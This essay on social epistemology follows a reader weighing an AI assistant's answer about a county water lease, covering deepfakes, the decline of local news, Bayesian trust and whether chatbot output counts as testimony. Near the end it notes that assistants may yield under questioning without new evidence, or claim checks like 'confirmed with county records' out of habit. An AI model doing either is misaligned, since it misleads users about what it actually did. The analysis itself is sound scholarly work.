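Some internalists set a standard that Anna would also fail. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a reliable source is not enough for knowledge. People must understand the basis for a claim or, if they can't, consistently evaluate the reliability of the sources they get it from. Hila worries that people who get reliably correct answers from language models will stop doing either. By this standard Anna doesn't know about the lease, because she has never looked into who checks her news. The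 standard is too strict for most purposes because, as Hardwig argued, people in a complex society can examine only a few of the sources they depend on. But it does identify a risk for Anna, who benefits from good checkers and would not notice if she lost them.

So Beth can trust reasonably and still lack knowledge. This matters when she speaks to other people. If she tells her neighbours she knows the board has leased the water, they may stop looking for better evidence, and may repeat the claim on her authority. They can judge for themselves if she says that she read it and hasn't seen it confirmed.

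### Recordings as a backstop

A check on speakers that didn't depend on reporters would help Beth. Rini calls the recordings that keep speakers honest a backstop of this kind, though only for public events, since most people don't expect to be recorded at home.

Rini thinks recordings can do this because they give us something close to seeing for ourselves. In a Berlin museum she saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of the Temple of Concordia in Sicily. She had been to the temple and sensed something was wrong but couldn't say what. A photograph showed that the view is impossible. Klenze had rearranged the scene to make a better picture. For Rini, a painting is like testimony because we depend on the painter's skill and honesty. A photograph or video depends much less on its maker's skill and honesty, so it can correct testimony from outside.

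Deepfakes would take this away by making a recording only as good as its maker's reputation. Rini worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing genuine recordings. She asks us to imagine Nixon claiming that software had fabricated his voice on the Watergate tape. She calls a public dispute of this kind a "backstop crisis". Something like it happened in Gabon in late 2018, when opponents of President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, claimed that a video of him was machine-made. It probably wasn't, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. After enough such disputes, Rini fears, speakers will no longer worry about being recorded, because they can always say the recording is fake.

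A case from 2016 shows what would be lost. A reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed it. The videos were convincing because everyone assumed nobody could produce two matching fakes so quickly.

Rini argues that fake video is a more serious problem than Photoshop, which has been around for decades without stopping people from learning things from photographs. Video is more gripping than still pictures, and machine learning makes it possible to produce fakes quickly, in quantity and to order. Her most interesting reason is that people have relied on video to check photographs. When a strange picture of Joe Biden at a rally circulated in 2019, a journalist went looking for the video. If people stop trusting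 video, they have nothing further to turn to.

### Were recordings ever independent?

Habgood-Coote thinks Rini has misdescribed why recordings deserved trust. He draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who points out that digital photographs are easy to alter, yet people still rely on news photographs. According to Lopes, they do so because faking them is unprofessional and news organisations punish it. On this view, a news photograph is like Goldberg's thermometer. When we trust one, we depend on a group of people following rules, as we did long before deepfakes.

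The history supports Habgood-Coote. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert sold photographs of its atrocities that he had made by posing actors and pasting in the heads of real communards. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and that year the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". The camera alone did not prevent fakery. Habgood-Coote follows the historian Andie Tucher, who argues that journalists built a professional identity around reporting facts and turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers then used the word against colleagues who altered pictures. Fakes still appeared, notably in the *New York Evening Graphic* of the 1920s, though they now broke a professional rule.

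He concludes that deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but do not change the kind of knowledge they give. He argues that if deepfakes were bad enough to destroy that knowledge, earlier faking would have destroyed it too. This last step is weak, because readers in 1898 may have learned little from newspaper pictures, and a large enough drop in reliability can have the effect that Rini fears. Rini could also reply that machines make fakes faster and in greater numbers.

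Another part of Lopes's case is out of date. He describes the deepfakes of 2022 as crude, citing a video of Volodymyr Zelensky in which the head sat off-centre on the neck, and he stresses how much skill a good one takes. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, calls competent deepfakes nearly indistinguishable from genuine recordings, and OpenAI released Sora 2, a new version of its video generator, in September 2025. But Lopes's point holds however good deepfakes become, because it doesn't depend on their being hard to make.

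Wilde accepts that fakes have become easier to make and harder to detect, but still argues for relying on institutions. An editor or a court may expose a fake that no viewer can spot by asking who filmed it, when, and who has had the file since. *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), a podcast episode, discusses similar responses, along with what deepfakes did and did not do in the 2024 elections. Even a label recording where a file came from is useful only if people have grounds to trust whoever issued it. The title of Wihbey (2025), *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, states a view close to Wilde's. But these institutions include the newsrooms that have been losing their staff.

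### Journalism as a backstop

Studies of newspaper closures suggest that local papers restrained officials and companies, even though news stories are themselves testimony. This counts against Rini's claim that only something independent of testimony can keep testimony honest. One explanation, which Habgood-Coote suggests in a footnote, is that different sources of testimony may act as backstops for one another, with none more basic than the rest. A rival paper can check another, even though its readers have to take its word, so long as it gathers its own evidence and would gain by showing that the other was wrong. Two websites that copy the same announcement from the board do not check each other in this way.

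This explanation fits the Lewandowski case better than Rini's own does. Cameras had recorded the incident, but reporters found it by going through the footage. In Beth's county, a resident's phone may hold a recording of the chairman promising never to lease the water, but the chairman has little to fear unless someone knows of the recording and has a reason to look for it. This suggests that losing reporters weakens recordings as a check even where nobody makes a deepfake.

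Habgood-Coote would resist the conclusion that we should simply restore the old newspapers. He thinks people who fear deepfakes often imagine a past in which established institutions told the truth, and so defend those institutions without asking what was wrong with them. He gives the example of colour film, which manufacturers and printers adjusted until the 1980s to show white skin accurately, using reference cards with pictures of pale women. As a result, unaltered photographs often left dark-skinned faces in shadow. He also points to checking by people outside the press, such as the hashtag Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black.

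That campaign could draw on many people who were well placed to recognise an impostor. Few people are as well placed to recognise a false account of a county board, because it may contradict nothing that residents have seen. But recordings have helped people whom the press and the public disbelieved. Rini notes that phone videos of police brutality gave Black Americans evidence when their testimony alone had not been accepted as such. Depending on the word of trusted institutions again would harm them more than others.

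Rini's remarks on "transition costs" also apply to newspapers. People managed without recordings before the nineteenth century, but they had learned how to, and nobody alive today has learned this. Rini expects that if recordings lose their authority, some people will believe too much and others will become paranoid. Beth has a similar problem, because she has had no practice doing without reporters.

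Her county could post a video of every board meeting so that she could watch the vote herself, but she would still need to know that the video was complete. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination was genuine, but the journalist Max Holland argues that Zapruder started filming after the first shot, and that the film misled investigators because they assumed it showed every shot. If the board's video began after the discussion of the lease, a reporter who had been in the room could say so.

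## By how much should trust fall when checking weakens?

Once Beth learns that her newspaper's reporter missed the meeting, she should be less sure that the board has leased the water system. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how probabilities change with new evidence, lets her work out how much less. She needs her prior, meaning how likely a lease seemed before she read anything. She also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how often a source reports a lease when there is one, divided by how often it reports a lease when there isn't. The rule is simplest with odds, where a probability of 0.3 becomes 3 to 7:

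odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Nobody has measured these quantities for Beth's county, so every number about it is illustrative. Suppose her prior that a lease exists is 0.3, and that a well-checked source reports a lease 90% of the time when there is one and 3% of the time when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.03 = 30. Multiplying odds of 3 to 7 by 30 gives 90 to 7, a probability of about 0.93. Suppose the editor then leaves, the rival paper closes and the rate of false reports rises from 3% to 15%. The ratio falls to 6, the odds to 18 to 7 and the probability to about 0.72, so Beth's chance of being wrong if she believes the report rises from about 7% to 28%.

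The source in this example still finds as many real leases as before, so its reports are less reliable only because more of them are false. Missing more real leases would make its reports much less unreliable than this. If the source kept its false reports at 3% but found only 60% of real leases, the ratio would be 20, and Beth could still be about 90% sure of a lease it reported.

How far her confidence should fall also depends on how surprising the claim is. With the same illustrative error rates, the results for different priors are:

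| Probability before the report | After a report from the well-checked source | After a report from the weakly checked source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

When checking weakens, a reader who already thought a reported lease was likely to exist should become only slightly less confident in it. If she had given the lease one chance in twenty, the same weakening turns a report she should probably believe into one she should probably not believe. This is bad for reporting on scandals, which usually seem unlikely at first. Few people would have guessed, for example, how much Bell's town manager earned.

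### What a second report adds

Beth could look for another source. If it is as weakly checked as the first but independent of it, she can multiply the two ratios. Six times six is 36, which brings the probability of a lease back up to about 0.94, slightly higher than one well-checked source gives.

If the second site merely copied the first, it would have reported a lease whenever the first did, true or not. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a lease stays at 0.72. If Beth thinks there is an even chance that it copied, the two reports would appear together 85.5% of the time when there is a lease and about 8.6% of the time when there isn't. The pair's likelihood ratio is then about 10, and the probability of a lease is about 0.81. It is a mistake to count copies as separate sources. Someone who read the same story on three sites and treated them as independent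 would be 99% sure on the strength of one weak source. Asking several AI assistants can mislead in the same way if they share errors.

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann state that a story that fits together should raise our confidence only if its sources are independent and at least partly reliable. In their chapter on testimony (2003), they discuss "too odd not to be true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses to an unlikely story can earn more confidence than witnesses to a likely one. Suppose two sites both say that the lease runs for 43 years. Two writers who were guessing would probably not both choose 43, so the match suggests that both have seen the contract. Copying would also produce a match, so the oddness of the number helps only if Beth can rule copying out.

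### What silence is worth

Before the board met, Beth might have reasoned that there was no lease because she would have heard about one. The strength of that reasoning depends on coverage. Suppose coverage is 0.95. Leaving false reports aside, silence is certain if there is no lease and has a probability of 0.05 if there is one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05, and the probability of a lease drops from 0.3 to about 0.02. With coverage of 0.4, the ratio is 0.6, and the probability drops only to about 0.20. If coverage has fallen to 0.4 and she still reasons as if it were 0.95, she will underestimate the probability of an unreported lease by a factor of about ten.

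The same calculation applies to the lack of a correction. Suppose Beth has read the weakly checked report and gives it a probability of 0.72, and nobody contradicts it for a week. If a false report would have been corrected 80% of the time, and nobody would wrongly "correct" a true one, the week without a correction raises the probability to 0.93. If the chance of a correction was only 10%, the probability rises to 0.74. Time without a correction should therefore raise trust in a report much less when few people are checking it.

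### When lying starts to pay

The false-report rate has so far been a fixed number that Beth puts into the formula. But it depends partly on checking, because people tempted to lie consider whether they will be caught. Suppose a speaker gains G from a lie and loses L if somebody exposes it. If the chance of exposure is p, his expected loss is p × L, so lying benefits him on average only when p is below G/L.

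Suppose a company spokesman would gain the equivalent of $100,000 from a false statement about the lease and lose $500,000 if a reporter exposed it. On average, he gains by lying only if the chance of exposure is below 0.2. He therefore keeps telling the truth when that chance drops from 0.6 to 0.25, but starts to lie when it drops further to 0.15. A large loss of checking can thus leave his behaviour unchanged, and a small further loss can change it abruptly.

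A whole county would probably change more smoothly, since people's gains and losses differ. Speakers can also shade the truth instead of choosing between honesty and an outright lie. In the model in *Truth and Deception* (2026), a speaker who would lose more by lying distorts his message less. Listeners can even recover the full truth from his message if he would lose the right amount by lying and enough by deceiving them.

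Checkers respond to liars as well. Economists study this with the inspection game, usually played between an employee who may shirk and an employer who may pay to inspect. Here the employee is a speaker who may lie, and the employer is a newspaper that may pay to check what he says. If the speaker always told the truth, the paper would stop checking to save money. He would then start lying, the paper would start checking again, and he would stop. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

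Suppose a check costs the paper k, and catching a lie gains it V in readers and reputation. If the speaker lies at rate q, a check brings in q × V on average. The paper is indifferent between checking and not checking when q × V = k, so the equilibrium rate of lying is k/V. The speaker is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the chance of a check is G/L, so that is the equilibrium rate of checking.

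Suppose k/V rises from 0.05 to 0.20, either because the paper has lost the reporter who knew whom to call or because fewer subscribers care about an exposé. The speaker then goes from lying one time in twenty to one time in five. The rate of checking stays at G/L, because neither G nor L has changed, so someone who counted fact-checks would see nothing wrong. If Beth's source reported non-existent leases at these rates, the same report would take her confidence to 0.89 before the change and only 0.66 after it.

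The result is strange because each side's costs and incentives determine the other side's behaviour. Tsebelis (1990) applied the same kind of reasoning to criminals and police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. By this reasoning, heavier penalties for lying in Beth's county would lead the local paper to check less often and leave the amount of lying unchanged.

That conclusion assumes that both sides choose at the same moment and that neither can make a binding promise. If a fact-checker announced that it would check a random share of statements, slightly above G/L, and kept its word even when it found no lies, lying would be unprofitable. The conclusion also assumes that V stays the same when L rises. If a worse disgrace for the liar sells more newspapers, heavier penalties do reduce lying.

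The game also assumes that the paper can always check more. A paper with one reporter may be unable to do so even when lies become common, so the chance of exposure can fall below G/L and stay there. If k exceeds V, the paper never checks and the speaker always lies.

People in laboratory experiments follow the theory only roughly. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) used payoffs for which the one-round equilibrium had employers inspecting and employees shirking 75% of the time each. Over repeated rounds, employers inspected about 70% of the time, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. When employers could also give bonuses without inspecting first, shirking fell to 15%. That remedy would be hard to copy in a county, because the employers could tell from their own earnings whether an employee had worked,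 while Beth has no such signal about her newspaper.

The predicted effect of costlier checking has more support. *Spike-based Decision Learning of Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Games* (Friedrich and Senn, 2012) used a version of the game in which the equilibrium rate of shirking equals the cost of inspection, while the equilibrium rate of inspection stays constant. As the cost was raised in steps, a simulated network of neurons that learned by playing came close to the equilibrium, and it shirked about as often as human players did at each cost. Beth has reason to expect more lies when checking becomes expensive, but she shouldn't take "four times as many" literally.

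Other models make different predictions about how much checking people will do. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) assumes, plausibly, that verifying a claim becomes harder as AI-generated content becomes more common or less accurate. In the model, people then verify less. Each person also verifies more when her neighbours do, so a decline in one place can spread.

Making checks cheaper does not always help either. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) describes conditions under which cheaper checking leads readers to check more often but know less, because the sender stops putting any information into his public statement and the extra checks don't make up for the loss. The result holds only for a particular range of costs, but it is a reason not to assume that a cheap fact-checking tool will restore what a newsroom provided.

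### Reputations

A newspaper publishes every day and has a reputation to lose. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. A source becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate and useful, which gives even a selfish source a reason to be honest for a long time. In some situations, however, the source gains more by using its reputation to deceive people.

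A good record is therefore weaker evidence when the stakes suddenly rise. A website that wanted to mislead the county about a water contract worth millions would have good reason to build a reputation first by reporting road closures accurately for two years. Lying about the contract would normally destroy that reputation, but if nobody notices the lie, the website remains as credible as before.

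Honest mistakes make a liar harder to identify. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) models insiders and market gurus who make announcements based on imperfect information. Since an honest adviser is sometimes wrong too, the public can't be sure whether a false forecast was a lie or a mistake, and a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". As an illustration, suppose honest sources are wrong 10% of the time and dishonest ones 20% of the time, and Beth thinks a source is equally likely to be either. One false report raises the probability that it is dishonest only from 0.50 to 0.67. If honest sources never erred, the same report would raise it to 1.

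The inspection game leaves out honest mistakes, since every false statement in it is a lie. But when a paper loses its editors, false reports can become more common even if nobody has become less honest. The rise from 3% to 15% in Beth's example could consist entirely of honest mistakes.

### When nobody knows the error rate

The biggest simplification in these calculations is that Beth knows the error rates, which in practice she would have to estimate. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish two ways to do this. An outcome-based estimate compares what a source said with what turned out to be true, as people can do with pregnancy tests. A belief-based estimate depends on how well the source's reports fit what the hearer already thinks. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) adds that the outcome-based method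 strictly applies only when the outcomes are completely certain. Reporters and fact-checkers supplied many of the outcomes readers could use, though never with complete certainty, and without them readers are left judging sources by their own opinions.

The model that Bovens and Hartmann proposed in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how that works. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. Let h be the hearer's prior for the claim, r the probability she gives to the source's being reliable, and a the chance that a randomiser would make this report. After the report:

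P(claim is true) = h(r + (1 − r)a) ÷ [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

P(source is reliable) = hr ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose Beth's prior for a lease is 0.3, she gives the page a 0.6 chance of being reliable, and a is 0.5. After reading the page, she should raise her probability of a lease to 0.63 and lower her probability that the page is reliable to 0.47. Her neighbour, who has long suspected the board, starts at 0.7 for the lease and has the same opinion of the page. He ends at 0.90 for the lease and 0.68 for the page's reliability, so the same report that lowered her trust in the page raised his.

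Neither has reasoned badly, because a source that reports unlikely things is more likely to be wrong. The problem arises if no outcome ever corrects them. Merdes and colleagues tested this with simulated hearers who began with a trust of about two-thirds and received ten reports from one source. Hearers who adjusted their trust after each report formed hardly more accurate beliefs than hearers who never adjusted it. None of them learned to recognise a consistent liar, because they started by trusting him and took his consistency as a reason to trust him more. When the researchers told them how often claims of this kind were true, hearers who could allow for the source being a liar judged him better, but their beliefs about the claim improved only to a limited extent. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither this model nor its main rival, by Erik Olsson, solves the problem without a record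 of past accuracy.

The original version of Bovens and Hartmann's model also awkwardly implies that any source that contradicts itself must be a randomiser, since a perfectly reliable source can't. Under this rule, a newspaper that printed a story about the lease and corrected it the next day would lose all credibility, while one that never corrected anything would keep its credibility. Readers who react to corrections this way punish the papers that still check.

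Hearers can also come to disagree more about a claim without letting their opinions about it influence how they weigh the evidence. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that different initial views of the sources' reliability can be enough.

A hearer who doubts a source's accuracy can include that doubt in the calculation. Noor and Yang's *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes someone who gives some weight to a source's stated accuracy and the rest to an alternative. Suppose Beth thinks there is an 80% chance that the page is as good as the well-checked source and a 20% chance that it reports a lease half the time, whatever the board has done. The chance of a report is then 0.82 if there is a lease and 0.124 if there isn't. The ratio drops from 30 to about 6.6, and the probability of a lease from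 0.93 to 0.74. A one-in-five suspicion that nobody checks the page lowers her confidence almost as much as knowing that its rate of false reports had risen to 15%.

Noor and Yang also show how partial trust can lead a person who always follows Bayes' rule into something like confirmation bias. For example, a student half-trusts her adviser's feedback. If she is already confident that her research is strong, criticism seems more likely to come from an unreliable judge than from an accurate one, so she trusts the adviser less and discounts the criticism, whereas praise would have raised her trust. On average, her confidence grows when it shouldn't. This is a bias because Noor and Yang assume the adviser's feedback really is as accurate as it is said to be. In a county where nobody checks the news, a reader's suspicion of a source may be correct, and the reader is then right to discount its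 reports.

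## Is an AI assistant's answer testimony?

Beth has been weighing a web page that she has not read. She read only an AI assistant's answer, with a link to the page. If that answer is testimony, the theories of testimony apply to it, so she may have a presumptive right to believe it, and someone owed her an honest and careful report. If it is an instrument reading, like the number on a thermometer, nobody has told her anything, and she should believe it only as far as she has evidence that assistants get this sort of thing right.

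Whether an AI assistant's answer counts as testimony matters less to reductionists, who want evidence that human speakers are reliable too, than to anti-reductionists. It matters most to philosophers who think a hearer's reason to believe comes from the speaker's willingness to take responsibility for what they say.

### Vouching for a claim

These philosophers hold the assurance view, which says that telling someone something gives her a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint that a man leaves in an ice cream shop by accident is still evidence that he was there, but he cannot accidentally assure anybody that he was there. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that a statement becomes a reason to believe because the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more exact definition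 by Edward Hinchman. A speaker tells a hearer something only if the hearer recognises that the speaker intends to give her a reason to believe it, intends her to recognise this, and intends her to get the reason directly from recognising it.

A neighbour who says he watched the vote does all this, and Beth can reproach him if he made it up. An assistant cannot do it unless it has intentions about what Beth thinks, and most philosophers doubt that it does. Its maker hardly vouches for the answer either, since companies usually warn that the assistant can make mistakes. So on the assurance view, nobody has given Beth their word about the lease, at least until she opens the link.

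Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that theories of testimony commonly exclude machines. Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic train announcements "fake testimony". Goldberg says that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our use of the program, but never the computer. Yet Fricker also thinks a passenger who finds out that the announcer is a machine can go on believing the announcement. Whether a source testifies is therefore a separate question from whether we can learn from it.

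Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view supports separating them. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and judges speakers equally well, but he has assured only you. It is hard to see why your belief should be better supported than hers. Beth is in much the same position as Evelyn, because the page's writer vouched for the story to the page's readers and the assistant passed it on to her. If Evelyn's belief is as well supported as yours, Beth can have as good a reason as those readers, provided the assistant reproduced the story accurately.

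Hinchman's conditions are also demanding for hearers. Children cannot usually think about what one person intends another to recognise until they are about five or six, but they learn from their parents long before that. The assurance view therefore seems wrong as a general account of how people learn from others. It still shows that Beth lacks a person who must explain himself if the story is false.

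### The charge of indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater also object, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), that language models have no regard for truth. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. They conclude that its output, even when correct, is bullshit at least in a weak sense, because no concern for truth goes into producing it. They dislike calling a model's errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

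*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) reports a reply from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that further training for correctness after this first stage can give a model the function of producing true sentences. This fits Graham's account of functions, since people use chatbots for many purposes only because the answers are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots still exist.

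Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that truth plays some part in producing the output. But a pattern that separates familiar truths from familiar falsehoods cannot reveal how a county board voted last week, so for that the assistant depends on whatever page it finds.

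People learn the temperature from thermometers, which don't care about the truth either. But the assistant's indifference leaves Beth with one less way to judge what she hears. If the chairman admitted to a lease, she could believe him because the admission would hurt him. She cannot reason this way about the assistant, because no answer can embarrass it. She can still reason this way about the chairman if the assistant quotes him correctly.

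### Learning from words instead of beliefs

Lackey gives the strongest reason for thinking that a source's lack of beliefs need not matter. She imagines Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to nine-year-olds. Relying on the textbooks she has read, Stella tells the class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she does not believe. Lackey argues that the pupils can still come to know it from her. If so, hearers learn from what a speaker says, and the speaker need not know it. An AI assistant that accurately repeats a sound report might then pass on knowledge as Stella does.

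Lackey's definition of testimony also seems open to machines. It includes communications that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, whether or not anyone intended them to, such as Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death. But Freiman notes that Lackey restricts testimony to persons, because only persons have the intentions, desires and motives that make them different from other sources. This restriction could seem inconsistent with Lackey's own argument, but Stella has more than reliable words. She has chosen to teach what the textbook says, knows that this is her job, and could lose it if she taught something else. The example shows that a speaker need not believe what she says, but not that we can do without a speaker who has duties.

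In *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays, Begby writes that Burge's Acceptance Principle doesn't assume that most of what people say is true. Burge extended the principle to some computer output in a 1998 essay on computer proof. The best-known computer proof is of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced it in 1976, after a computer had checked far more cases than they could have by hand.

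According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge's argument for the principle begins with the claim that speech and writing indicate thought. This step is no longer safe with an AI assistant, because a model can write a clear sentence about a lease that nobody has ever thought about. A defender of Burge can reply that rational people built the model and wrote the text it learned from. That reply is good for a proof program, since its designers made each step preserve truth and other mathematicians can run it again. It is weak for news, because nobody designed the assistant to preserve the truth at each step from the board's vote to Beth's screen.

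### Can a chatbot assert anything?

Some philosophers ask first whether a chatbot can assert anything. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. Williams and Bayne find this unconvincing but take the possibility of chatbot assertion seriously. Chatbots defend their statements against challenges, give reasons and often withdraw errors. People worry when a chatbot states a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes a short story on request, so they already treat some of its output as presenting things as true.

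Critics object that asserting something requires understanding it, being able to believe it, and having some grasp of what the listener thinks. Butlin and Viebahn add that others must be able to penalise the speaker for false statements, a requirement that bears directly on the weakening of the institutions that check testimony. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. To illustrate the last condition, they imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but no one can punish it, because nothing is bad for it. They think that listeners do keep track of chatbots' credibility and that chatbots may be sensitive to this, but that losing credibility is not bad for them.

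Perhaps a chatbot's maker is asserting what the chatbot says. Philip Nickel suggests that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne reply that the father knew what he wanted, but nobody at the company had a particular answer in mind. The comparison works better when an organisation adopts a system's output as its own, as when a police department lets a system issue traffic fines. If the county clerk's office ran an assistant and took responsibility for its answers, Beth would have the county's testimony about the lease.

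Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only in part. They claim no other resemblance between chatbots and toddlers. The idea is attractive because most of the abilities in dispute come in degrees, but it gives little guidance on how far to believe a particular answer. As *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out, one can grant that machines only "quasi-assert" without accepting that they convey knowledge any differently from people.

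Butlin and Viebahn's last condition matters more to Beth, even if it is wrong as a definition of assertion, because speakers who fear exposure take more care. An assistant faces no penalty for a false answer, and its maker faces very little for one false answer about one county. Possibly only Beth will see that answer, whereas a newspaper's mistake about the lease appears in front of all its readers, any of whom may write in. The maker has good reason to reduce errors that many users notice, but hardly any to find this one.

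### Between a witness and a thermometer

Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for answers that meet three conditions. The answer states or implies a claim, an AI system generates and delivers it without any other person's direct involvement, and receiving it feels much like hearing from a person. When a phone reads out a text message from your brother, the testimony is still his. A defibrillator's spoken instructions don't count because somebody wrote and recorded them in advance. Freiman's example is a virtual assistant's statement, based on World Health Organization data, of how many Covid vaccine doses people have received. It counts because no person ever thought of that sentence.

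On this account, Beth has AI-testimony about the lease. Freiman thinks the people and institutions behind the machine are responsible for the testimony's truth, but he leaves open how they share that responsibility, a difficulty called the "problem of many hands". The page's writer, the engineers, the people who rated training answers and the company all contributed to what Beth read, and each can blame the others if it is wrong. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony but argues that Freiman's related notion of "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary.

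Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a better name does not settle when to believe an answer. Bell also doubts that Freiman's definition picks out the right cases. Suppose a student generates several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union and hands one in as her own. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The definition may exclude this essay because a person was involved in choosing it.

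Bell suggests that we reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. We can then apply a conclusion about people to an AI system if the features that support the conclusion have counterparts in the system and no known difference undermines it. Hardwig held that a layman can rationally defer to an expert whose reasoning he can't follow. Amber Ross adapts his conditions to AI systems whose workings nobody can explain and adds others, including that no transparent system can do the job. If two assistants disagreed about the lease, Beth could compare them as she would compare two experts, by their past accuracy and possible biases. But she may have little evidence of either, and the philosopher P. D. Magnus argues that the usual ways of judging claims on the internet work badly for chatbots.

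Bell accepts that the method helps less with questions that depend on a system's inner workings or training, and lists vulnerability to the consequences of error among the human traits that machines lack. This lack is a serious limit where checking has weakened. A human witness may be careful because somebody could catch him out, so if Beth pictures the assistant as a witness, she should picture one who faces no consequences for being wrong.

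In a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco compared treating generative AI as an external instrument, as an artificial agent, as an extension of the user and as part of a group agent, and suggested that different models may suit different technologies. The instrument model would suit a program that only looks up recorded votes, and Beth should then ask whether its database is complete. The group model would suit a newsroom whose editors check what an assistant drafts, and she should then ask whether the editors do their job. Her own assistant fits neither model well, because it searches like an instrument but then writes up the result like a reporter, with no editor to check it.

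### Other people's words with the names removed

An assistant's text ultimately comes from people. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe chatbot users as dealing with a filtered version of information already on the web. On this view, Beth has read human testimony with the speakers' names removed.

Edward Mark, another speaker at the Irvine conference, treats a model's answer as an indirect report of what some speaker would say. He thinks that a user may believe it if four conditions hold:

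- The speaker is an authority on the subject.
- The speaker has actually asserted the claim somewhere.
- The model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
- The user justifiably believes that it does.

Almost any textbook author could be the speaker when the question is about the boiling point of water, but for the lease the only candidate may be the writer of the linked page, and Beth doesn't know whether he is an authority on anything. Mark's account also separates two mistakes that look the same on her screen. If the page is wrong, its writer is responsible. If the assistant garbled a correct page, the writer is not at fault, and Beth can complain only to the company, whatever its legal liability may be.

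Some of an answer's wording comes from examples that developers chose for training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) found that the standard sentences in which chatbots deny being conscious were almost absent from the enormous body of text used in early training, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose for a later stage. Šekrst argues that such statements are evidence only if, among other things, what they describe helped to cause them. The same test applies to a phrase like "I've confirmed this with county records". It is evidence of a check if the assistant consulted the records and wrote the phrase as a result, but not if the phrase is only a habit from training.

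Of these accounts, the one on which assistants pass on other people's words fits the lease best, because it directs attention to whoever saw the vote or read the contract. It fits less well when a model combines many sources into a conclusion that appears in none of them, since no author vouched for it.

### What it changes for Beth

Many of these disagreements make no difference to what Beth should do. She needs to know where the claim came from, whether or not chatbots have something like beliefs or their answers deserve a name of their own. Now that she knows the newspaper's reporter missed the meeting, it also matters little whether she was entitled to believe the answer at first.

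It does matter whether Beth treats the assistant as a witness when she questions it. If she asks a neighbour whether he is sure, he can remember whether he was at the meeting, and she can learn something from his hesitation. If she asks the assistant the same question, it may apologise and change its answer without having found anything new. Heersmink and colleagues warn that chatbots' fluent conversation and use of "I" lead people to see them as human and so trust them more. Beth should give weight to the assistant's second answer only if it cites a new source, such as the board's minutes.

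It also matters whether she mentions the page when she tells her neighbours. If she says only that the board has leased the water system, she may be the first person to vouch for the assistant's version, and they will blame her if it is false.

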